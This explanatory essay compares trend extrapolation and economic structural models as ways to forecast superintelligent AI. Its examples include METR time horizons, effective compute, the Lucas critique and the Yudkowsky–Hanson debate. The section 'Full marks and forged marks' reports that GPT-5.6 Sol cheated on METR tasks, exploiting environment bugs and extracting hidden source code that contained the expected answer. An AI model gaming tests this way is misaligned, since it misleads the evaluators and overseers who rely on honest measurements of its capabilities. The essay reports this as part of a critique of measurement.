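# Forecasting superintelligent AI from economic models of civilisation and from fitted trends

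## What is the difference between extending a trend and modelling a civilisation?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, and there are two main ways to forecast when one might appear. *Trend extrapolation* fits a curve to the past values of a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the computing power behind the largest AI systems, and extends the curve without modelling the causes of the growth. A *structural model* uses equations to describe those causes, such as research effort and investment, and derives the future path from them. When the equations cover a whole economy, including its population, machines and science, the result is a small model of a civilisation. Economists used both methods, and argued over them, long before anyone applied either to AI.

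### What the forecasts are about

Forecasters choose very different milestones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts, which is a higher bar than the definition above. In its example, tens of thousands of experts spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and a superintelligence reliably does better in a tenth of the time or less. Many published forecasts are about a much lower bar, artificial general intelligence (AGI). This usually means AI about as capable as a typical person or professional across most cognitive work, and the report places it at the level of the median human. To get a date for superintelligence from a date for AGI, a forecaster must also make an assumption about what happens in between.

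A forecast may concern when a capability will first exist, how fast progress will be after that, or how fast the economy will grow. Two forecasters can agree that AI will match typical professionals in 2032 and still differ by twenty years about when superintelligence will arrive, because one expects AI systems to speed up AI research and the other expects the research to get harder quickly enough to cancel out that help.

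A forecast date for AGI is not enough to predict when gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year) will start to grow faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, distinguishes the existence of a capability from its deployment in products and from its measurable effect on society. In its example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster than electric motors, as Sarma and colleagues also point out, so the delay for AI may be much shorter.

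### One savings balance, two forecasts

Suppose someone's savings at the end of years one to four were 6,000, 12,000, 18,000 and 24,000 euros. Trend extrapolation needs only those four numbers. They lie on a straight line that rises by 6,000 a year, so the forecast for the end of year seven is 42,000 euros.

A structural model of the same balance starts from wages and spending. The saver earns 40,000 a year after tax and spends 34,000, which accounts for the past rise. The saver's job will end after year six. If spending stays the same and the saver finds no new job, the balance climbs to 36,000 at the end of year six and drops to 2,000 a year later. This forecast matches the trend forecast for two years and is 40,000 lower in the third.

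The model can also go wrong, because it needs three facts that the line does without, and a mistake in any of them carries into the forecast. A forecaster who forgot that the saver pays 3,000 a year for car repairs would put spending at 31,000 and predict savings of 9,000 a year, which would be wrong from the first year. The line avoids that error because the recorded balances already reflect the repairs. The line will also be right, and the model badly wrong, if the employer keeps the saver on after all.

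AI forecasters also have to choose between extending a trend and modelling what drives it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Forecasters can extend the time-horizon curve without knowing why it rises, but the curve doesn't show how long a time horizon AI would need to do a whole job.

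### People, capital, ideas and the research that connects them

An economic model of a civilisation has only a few parts. People supply labour, and some of them do research. Capital is the stock of machines and buildings, which for AI includes chips and data centres. Ideas are the designs, methods and algorithms that let the same people and machines produce more. These parts form a loop, because research uses labour and capital to produce new ideas, ideas raise output (everything the economy produces), and output funds more research as well as consumption and new machines. AI is unusual because a program that can do research is capital that does the work of people, and an economy can build data centres much faster than it can raise and train scientists. Whether the loop then speeds up or fades depends on the numbers in the growth equations, above all on how much harder each new idea is to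 find than the last.

Many of those numbers are elasticities. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. In *Lethal Model 2*, the Yale economist Nordhaus (1992) used an example small enough to work by hand to ask whether scarce land and resources must end economic growth. Output in his world economy depends on four inputs, which are labour (with an elasticity of 0.6), capital (0.2), land (0.1) and natural resources (0.1), and on a level of technology that raises the yield of all four. If the workforce grows by 1% and nothing else changes, output grows by 0.6%, so output per worker falls by about 0.4%. The four elasticities add up to one, so doubling all four inputs doubles output.

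Nordhaus took these elasticities from each input's share of national income instead of fitting his model to past growth. He assumed that each input earns what its last unit adds to output, which makes its elasticity equal to its income share. Setting a model's parameters from outside data or judgement, instead of fitting them to the series being forecast, is called *calibration*.

In one case of the calibrated model, population grows by 1% a year, land stays fixed, the use of natural resources shrinks by 0.5% a year and capital keeps pace with output. Without new technology, output per person then falls by about 0.3% a year and is roughly a quarter lower after a century. If technology improves by 1.5% a year, the middle of the 1 to 2% range that Nordhaus gives for developed countries, output per person grows by about 1.6% a year and reaches nearly five times its starting level after a century.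 Technology must improve by more than 0.25% a year for output per person to grow.

One parameter decides between decline and unending growth, and the equations do not determine its value. Nordhaus concluded that the dispute over limits to growth was empirical and that theory alone could not settle it. He granted that critics would have overstated their case if they had called the pessimistic outcome impossible. Unlike his model, models of AI progress often make the pace of technology depend on research. This completes the feedback loop, but it also adds parameters that national accounts do not record, such as how many human researchers a given quantity of AI can replace.

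### From the bare curve to the anchored model

AI forecasts vary in complexity. The simplest only extend a curve, like the line through the savings balance. For example, a forecaster might read a doubling time (how long a growing quantity takes to double) off a chart of time horizons and project it forward.

Other forecasters suggest causes for the trend they extend. Genewein and colleagues extrapolate *effective compute*, computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, and split its growth into three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold rise a year, or ten-billion-fold in a decade. All three factors are still extended trends. They give no equation to explain why investors would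 keep multiplying their spending by 2.5 each year, which would take it to more than nine thousand times its present level in ten years. Splitting the trend does let a sceptic reject one factor and keep the others. Genewein and colleagues calculate that with no further growth in spending, better hardware and algorithms would still make a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper every year, or about a million times cheaper in a decade.

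A calibrated model replaces some or all of these trends with equations. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, includes the feedback from AI systems to AI research. It uses the rate at which AI can substitute for human researchers, the fall in hardware costs and the gains in training efficiency to calculate how long AI would take to go from human-level to substantially superhuman. Sarma and colleagues consider the model most useful for making assumptions explicit, because a forecaster's view of the speed of automation largely determines whether they expect a gradual or a rapid transition.

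A forecaster can also anchor a model to a trend by choosing the uncertain parameters so that the model reproduces the measured past, and then letting the causes change. For the savings balance, this means setting spending at whatever figure yields the observed 6,000 a year, and then ending the job after year six. Anchoring corrects for forgotten car repairs, but it leaves some doubt about the causes. A wage of 40,000 with spending of 34,000 fits the four balances, and so does a wage of 60,000 with spending of 54,000. Both give 36,000 at the end of year six, but a year later the first saver has 2,000 left and the second is 18,000 in debt.

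Expert surveys and prediction markets fall outside this range. Surveys collect dates or probabilities from researchers, while forecasting platforms and markets pool the estimates or bets of many participants. One participant may have extended a curve, another may have used a model and a third may have done neither, and readers cannot tell from the median how many did each. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. These dates are old by now, but a gap of 69 years between such closely related questions is a reason to treat the answers as judgements and to ask what they are based on. Prediction platforms need criteria that someone can verify. This narrows the target, which Sarma and colleagues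 think probably makes the platforms' dates earlier.

### Koopmans and Nordhaus

Economists had a similar dispute in the 1940s. In 1946 Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, of the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, published *Measuring Business Cycles*. They recorded when many economic series rose and fell, how far and in what order, and left the explanation for later. Koopmans (1947) reviewed the book in *Measurement Without Theory* and compared their work to that of Kepler, who found the regularities in the planets' orbits before Newton found the law behind them. Koopmans respected the precedent but doubted that economists should wait to look for explanations until they had found the regularities. Hammond (2009), in *Theory and Measurement at the National Bureau*, writes that the review's title seemed to sum up what divided the Bureau from the Cowles Commission, a rising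 research group.

Koopmans reasoned that many "structural" equations, describing behaviour, legal rules and technology, together determine economic quantities. A regularity in the data may reflect several of these equations, so an observer cannot recover any one of them from the data alone, just as four savings balances cannot reveal the wage. The regularity will persist as long as all the underlying patterns do. Koopmans thought it fairly safe to assume that one pattern would stay stable for a while, but much riskier to assume it of a whole system, because habits, technology and policy change. He called a regularity that nobody has traced to its causes "an instrument of unknown reliability".

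Koopmans had three arguments. An investigator without a theory cannot tell which series deserve measurement, and Burns and Mitchell had spent only a few lines defending their choice of the seven series they studied most closely. Such an investigator also cannot predict the effect of a new policy. Finally, a theory lets the investigator extract more information from the same records by using individual monthly figures and known outside shocks such as wars, much of which is lost in averages over whole cycles. Koopmans acknowledged that these extra conclusions hold only if the theory's basic assumptions hold, and that the same data often cannot test those assumptions.

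Nordhaus made the reverse complaint in 1973 in "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data", a title that inverts Koopmans's. He was criticising *World Dynamics* (1971), in which Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) simulated the world's future, with population, resources and pollution among the variables. Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018), which sides firmly with Forrester, quotes Nordhaus's central charge: "Not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies." In an interview for Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974), Nordhaus said that Forrester assumed population grows faster as people get richer, whereas almost every empirical study had found the opposite. The model also had no technological progress, and no prices that would rise when a resource ran short and push firms to economise. Nordhaus said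 that changing the population assumption alone would make the results entirely different. He did credit the MIT modellers with being the first to make a global model explicit and quantitative.

*The debate on World dynamics* (Forrester, Low and Mass, 1974) replied to the charge, in a passage that Resilience reprints, by objecting that Nordhaus had compared a single relationship from the model with historical data in which other variables were also changing. According to Resilience, the complete model produced birth rates that roughly matched the historical pattern, and the modellers had chosen their constants with past data in view. "Without data" was probably too strong, at least for World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Critics often extend the complaint to World3, but by 1992 Nordhaus accepted that its builders seemed to have calibrated some equations to available data.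 His other objection, that such models are too complex to understand, has held up better. He told Oltmans that with 43 nonlinear relations "you don't have a prayer of understanding what you've built", and he preferred models of one or two equations.

Koopmans wanted theory and measurement to proceed together, and Nordhaus built structural models of his own, so neither economist was defending the opposite extreme. Koopmans's complaint applies to a forecast of superintelligence that extends effective compute at tenfold a year without explaining what keeps the spending going. Nordhaus's applies to a model of AI systems doing AI research if it gives no source for the rate at which those systems replace researchers, or if it is too large for a reader to see how far the answer depends on that rate.

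## How are AI trends extrapolated, and what dates do they give?

The AI trend that forecasters extend most often is METR's time horizon. METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because it was unclear what scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, meant for real work. The horizon is measured in hours of human work, so forecasters can estimate when it will reach a working day or a working year.

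### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of which a computer can mark automatically. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the tasks take people between one second and 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, explains how it measures these times. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For the remaining tasks, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

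METR then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which gives a probability of success for a task of any length. If t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a task exactly as long as the horizon, t/h is 1 and the probability is 50%. Ziegler and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which puts b near 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 80% of twelve-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and about 35% of two-hour tasks.

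In the last step, METR takes the logarithm of each leading model's horizon, plots it against the model's release date and fits a straight line. Each doubling of the horizon raises its logarithm by the same amount, so the slope of the line gives the doubling time. If the line rises by four doublings in two years, the doubling time is six months.

METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models in January with a larger suite of 228 tasks, known as Time Horizon 1.1. Some of the results were:

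| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The doubling time depends on the year in which the fitted line starts. It is about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. One reason is that horizons hardly grew during 2023. METR's table lists 3.5 minutes for the March version of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November version, and a line that starts in 2024 excludes that pause. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, so its later values are not strictly comparable with the January table.

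### Seven doublings to a working year

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours). To get from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon would have to grow 125-fold, which is almost exactly seven doublings (2^7 = 128).

At 89 days per doubling, this takes about 620 days and ends in January 2028. At 131 days it ends in November 2028, and at 196 days in February 2030. The next table shows the same calculation for both ends of the confidence interval.

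| Doubling time | Starting from 55 hours | Starting from 16 hours | Starting from 8.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | August 2027 | January 2028 | April 2028 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | March 2028 | November 2028 | March 2029 |
| 196 days (since 2019) | February 2029 | February 2030 | August 2030 |

The doubling time affects the date more than the starting value does. With a starting value of 16 hours, choosing a different first year for the fit changes the doubling time and can move the date by two years. Going from one end of the starting value's confidence interval to the other moves the date by eight months at the fastest rate and eighteen months at the slowest, even though the upper end is more than six times the lower. If the starting value is wrong by a factor of two, the date shifts by one doubling time, whereas an error in the doubling time is repeated in each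 of the seven doublings.

For the same reason, a mistake about the target has little effect on the forecast date. If the horizon must reach ten working years rather than one, it has to double another 3.3 times, which takes about ten months at the fastest rate and 21 months at the slowest. Forecasters who agree on the doubling time can therefore give dates within a couple of years of each other even if they disagree a great deal about what AI has to be able to do.

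*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review, gives the earlier chart's doubling time as four months and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. With a four-month doubling time, the seven doublings would end in September 2028.

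### Choosing a window, a curve and a set of tasks

The data don't determine which starting year is right. A long window contains more models, but some of them date from a time when companies built AI quite differently. A short window reflects current methods better but has fewer data points. Newsroom America attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. A forecaster who thinks this method gave AI a one-time boost has reason to prefer the slower long-run rate, while one who expects companies to keep finding such methods will use the recent rate. Either choice depends on a view about what causes progress, which fitting a straight line was supposed to make unnecessary.

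The forecaster also has to choose the shape of the curve. METR compared three shapes on models released from early 2019 to March 2025, and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejected a levelling-off curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but not evidence that none exists. The comparison also leaves out the models of late 2025 and 2026, and some forecasters now use curves in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

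The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to the larger suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of new estimates for the same models. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. Over seven doublings, the revision brings the forecast forward by eight months. METR thinks the new suite is an improvement, but it concedes that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks and that the new tasks probably reflect a slightly different trend.

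The estimates of how long tasks take humans are another weak point, especially for long tasks. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty about human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

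That mostly supports the extrapolation, which depends heavily on the doubling time. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If METR did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the horizon would seem to have grown more slowly than it did.

### A second trend and its change of slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model. A statistical model jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability, so Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link their tests. Genewein and colleagues recommend this technique, called benchmark stitching, for extrapolating capabilities. Epoch can add harder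 benchmarks when models master the old ones, so the index isn't limited by the hardest task in a single suite. Its drawback is that points on the index don't translate into hours or money.

In "AI capabilities progress has sped up", Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 and found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

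The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb for converting these points into hours. Among the models that METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% time horizon corresponds to a gain of about five ECI points. A gain of fifteen points a year therefore means one doubling every four months, and eight points a year means one every seven to eight months. These are close to the doubling times on METR's chart for the recent and the longer period, respectively. This agreement is partly to be expected, because the rule of thumb comes from models on the same chart. Still, the index draws on many benchmarks that METR doesn't use, and its change of slope supports starting the fit in 2024 rather than 2019.

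The slope may have changed again. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that, on Anthropic's version of the index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If all frontier models improved at that pace and the five-point rule still held, the horizon would double about every two months and pass 2,000 hours in the summer of 2027.

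Both conditions are doubtful. Naam points out that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors for much of this time, so its rate overstates how fast the best AI was improving. The higher estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), expects very fast progress, but accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. Outsiders can check only part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative.

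### Reliability and real work

A 50% success rate is a low standard for a project that takes a year. According to Naam, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was four hours, a quarter of the 16 hours in the worked example. If a forecaster requires 80% reliability and assumes the usual five-to-one ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, the forecast date is later by 2.3 doublings, or between seven and fifteen months. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates and expects the same at higher success rates. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

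AI performance on real work is harder to forecast from the chart. Naam compared the chart with figures from inside AI companies and concluded that models reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Horizons that forecasters derive from the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap arises because METR times professionals who start without any knowledge of the project. An expert who already knew the field might finish up to ten times faster.

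A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or fifteen months at the fastest of METR's three rates. A forecaster could add those months to the predicted date if AI improves as quickly on real work as on the benchmark, but Naam denies that it does. He finds that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict.

OpenAI's figures show faster growth at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* reports that the company's coding agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with the slow growth Naam reports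 at an 80% success rate if the agents' occasional success on difficult tasks is improving faster than their reliability on ordinary ones. Reliability is the more important measure for forecasting when AI could replace researchers.

### Full marks and forged marks

METR's suite is also running out of difficult tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes to show where performance falls off. When a model solves nearly everything, the result depends on a handful of long tasks, and a single broken one can change it a lot. METR therefore calls any measurement above 16 hours with the 1.1 suite unreliable. The worked example starts right at that limit.

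The November update adds tasks that would take people far longer, which raises the longest horizon METR can measure. But long tasks are expensive to time. To time a one-month task the way it times a one-hour task, METR would have to pay several skilled people for a month each. Estimating a task's length is cheaper, so the chart is likely to depend more on estimates as the horizon grows.

Cheating makes a model's horizon harder to measure. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Evaluators can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or drop it, and METR found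 that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on this choice. None of these options shows forecasters whether the model could have solved the task without cheating.

Difficulties of this sort most affect the newest models, which determine where the trend line ends. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to judge. Such tests can be more informative about a model's usefulness for research than another point on the chart, but they have no twenty-month or seven-year series of earlier results to extrapolate from.

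### From a long horizon to superintelligence

If the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 2028, then on METR's definitions an AI system would complete half of a set of software, machine-learning and security projects that would each take a skilled newcomer a year. Each would have to be a coherent project, since METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The system would not necessarily be a superintelligence, or even better than the best human programmers.

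Most jobs include work with other people and goals that a program can't grade. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the horizon for one kind of task is a thousand times shorter than for another, it needs about ten doublings to catch up to the other's current level. That would take nearly two and a half years at 89 days per doubling, or more than five years at 196. Models seem to lag in judgement. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

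A more basic problem is that METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who succeed at it. A task that no human can do therefore has no length on this scale, and a superintelligence would matter largely because it could do such tasks. The scale also doesn't record quality. If a model and a contractor both pass the test for an eight-hour task, their work counts equally, even when one solution is brilliant and the other barely works.

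Extrapolating effective compute instead of the horizon runs into the same difficulty. Genewein and colleagues consider compute fairly easy to forecast, and ask how it will turn into capabilities. If each step in capability needs ten times as much effective compute, exponential growth in compute brings only linear progress. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. They consider both outcomes, and anything between them, possible.

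Forecasters who extrapolate these trends to superintelligence usually also claim that AI will speed up AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Her warning about what would follow is conditional on this feedback loop occurring. The loop may well exist, but a line fitted to time horizons can't establish that. Forecasters also need equations, or at least an argument, for how much a better AI system adds to research.

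### Kurzweil's computers and the American economy

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from the history of computing to predict a "Singularity" in the mid-2040s, when human and artificial intelligence would merge. He based the prediction on his "law of accelerating returns", which *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes as modelled on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially and then levelling off. But he argued that a new technology with a steeper curve takes over each time, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He applied the law to everything since the Big Bang.

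Fisher and Severini trace this kind of extrapolation to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Kurzweil's law also implied faster economic growth, because faster technical progress should make workers more productive. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), recovers a forecast from a 2001 version of his essay on the law, in a paragraph that later reprints leave out. Kurzweil wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year, and that the underlying long-term rate would keep rising. From 2002 to 2024, growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years, 2004 and 2021. FAI attributes the first to the housing bubble and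 the second to the recovery from the pandemic.

The trend in computing held. Genewein and colleagues extrapolate a yearly 1.5-fold gain in computing per dollar that goes back six decades, and at that rate a dollar bought roughly 7,500 times as much computing in 2024 as in 2002. Kurzweil's mistake was to infer growth from computing without a tested model of how one leads to the other. Inferring superintelligence from a 2,000-hour horizon has much the same problem, and the horizon series is far shorter than his computing series.

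Kurzweil's later explanation, which FAI quotes from his 2024 book, is that gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, leaves out most of the benefit of free digital services. If Americans' time on Facebook is worth the minimum wage, the site gave them about $287 billion of value in 2020, far more than it earned from them in advertising. The explanation has some merit, but it does not make the forecast correct, because the forecast was about measured growth. FAI adds that if GDP misses most of the gains from computing, it may also miss those from AGI, which would make faster growth a poor sign of AGI's arrival.

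For its own extrapolation, FAI fitted a simple textbook time-series model to American growth from the end of 2020 and calculated the range in which 99% of future quarters should fall if nothing fundamental changed. A single quarter of growth at 10% a year would fall far outside that range and be strong evidence of a break in the trend, unless the country was recovering from a war, an epidemic or a financial crisis. A quarter at 5% would fall inside the range, so under this model growth could pass 5% in 2027, as an OpenAI employee known as Roon had guessed, without the trend having changed.

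## Why might a trend break just when the forecast matters?

Extending METR's curve to tasks that take a person a working year, in 2028, assumes that the people, money and methods behind it will keep producing progress at the same rate. This is a fair assumption for the next model or two. It is shakier for the years when superintelligence might appear, because by then AI systems may do much of the research, and companies or governments may hold them back because of what they can do. Economists had a similar problem in the 1970s, when governments based policy on a curve that had fitted the past well.

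### Lucas and the Phillips curve

The economist A. W. Phillips found that between 1861 and 1957, British wages rose faster when fewer people were out of work. Other economists turned this into a curve relating unemployment to inflation, and the large forecasting models of the early 1970s implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In 1976 the American economist Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that this trade-off would vanish once a government relied on it.

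Suppliers in Lucas's model see the price of their own product but not the general level of prices. When their price goes up, they can't tell whether demand for the product has grown, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising, which isn't. They therefore respond in part to any rise beyond the inflation they expected. Across the economy this gives

output above trend = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

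where β is how strongly suppliers respond to a rise they know to be specific to their product, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to that explanation.

Suppose θβ is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2%, as suppliers expect. In years with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend and more people have jobs, while in years with no inflation output is 1% below trend. An economist who plots these years finds a reliable line, with output half a per cent higher for each extra point of inflation. The government then raises inflation to 6% for good, expecting output to stay 2% above trend. It does for a while, but once suppliers expect 6%, inflation no longer exceeds their expectations, so output returns to trend with inflation three times as high as before. If the policy also makes prices more erratic, suppliers put less weight on any single price rise, so θ falls and the slope of the line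 changes too.

The line was fitted to accurate observations, but it failed because it left out suppliers' expectations, which had stayed constant throughout the data and changed with the policy. Lucas generalised this to any model that economists fit to people's past decisions, since people decide differently when their circumstances change.

The error can also be an underestimate. Economists had estimated the effect of a tax credit for buying equipment as if firms took each change in the credit to be permanent. Lucas considered firms that expect the credit to last about a year and then disappear for about five. They would rush to buy while it lasted, and on his rough figures the credit's effect would be 4.5 times as large as the standard method implied.

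Lucas thought the big economic models of his day forecast well over a few quarters, partly because forecasters kept refitting the equations and correcting them for recent errors. But the constant correction suggested that the parameters were drifting, and drift that hardly affects next quarter's forecast can make a long-run forecast worthless. AI forecasters also refit their models, and those who moved the start of METR's trend line from 2019 to 2024 more than halved the doubling time. The refit may well improve their forecast of the next AI model, but it is weak evidence about a model seven doublings away.

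### Faster engineers and Moore's law

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, applied Lucas's argument to AI. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that people with essentially the same kind of brain had produced all recorded technological progress. In 2001 he had asked Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law continued at the same rate past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered, on the spot, that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backwards, because chips improve through engineers' work and faster engineers should therefore improve them faster.

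Suppose that chips double in speed every 18 months, and that the engineers then start to run as software on the latest chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + ... = 36 months

and on paper the chips become infinitely fast after three years. Ten doublings would take human engineers fifteen years and these engineers just under three.

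Yudkowsky doesn't trust the figure and expects physical limits to intervene, but he does trust the direction. Minds running a million times as fast as ours could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he doubts anyone would still expect them to need eighteen months for the next generation of chips.

The size of the speed-up depends on facts that Moore's law doesn't include. Suppose half of the original 18 months is spent building factories and waiting for experiments, and this half never gets shorter. The second doubling then takes 13.5 months, and later ones approach nine. Ten doublings take nine years, which is faster than the original trend but far from an explosion.

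Yudkowsky's example of a trend break that someone foresaw is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each time the team pulled a control rod out another six inches, the neutron level rose and then flattened. Anyone extrapolating from those steps would have expected it to flatten again. Before the final twelve-inch pull, Fermi announced that the level would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, by which time it had grown about 16,000-fold. Fermi could predict this because he had worked out how many new neutrons each neutron would lead to, and knew that the final pull would take that number above one. Yudkowsky uses the reactor only to illustrate the reasoning, since nobody understood AI research as well as Fermi understood uranium.

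Yudkowsky's argument shows that a trend produced by researchers of constant ability can't rule out an acceleration once their ability improves. It doesn't show that one will happen, because new ideas might become harder to find as fast as the researchers get better. He replies that it would be an odd coincidence if research became much harder exactly when AI systems took it over. That is a fair reply to someone who expects no acceleration, but it doesn't provide a growth rate or a date. He concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that his own made only vague, qualitative predictions.

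### Hanson's demand for tested ideas

The economist Robin Hanson had debated these questions with Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008. The posts appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where "foom" means a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities. Hanson objected that anyone can invent a quantity like "difficulty" or "optimisation power" and build a theory on it that fits the past. He wanted forecasters to test such ideas first on familiar matters, where they can check many predictions quickly. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. For AI he preferred the concepts of growth economics, which researchers had spent decades checking against data, and he based his forecast on the few occasions when world growth had suddenly sped up.

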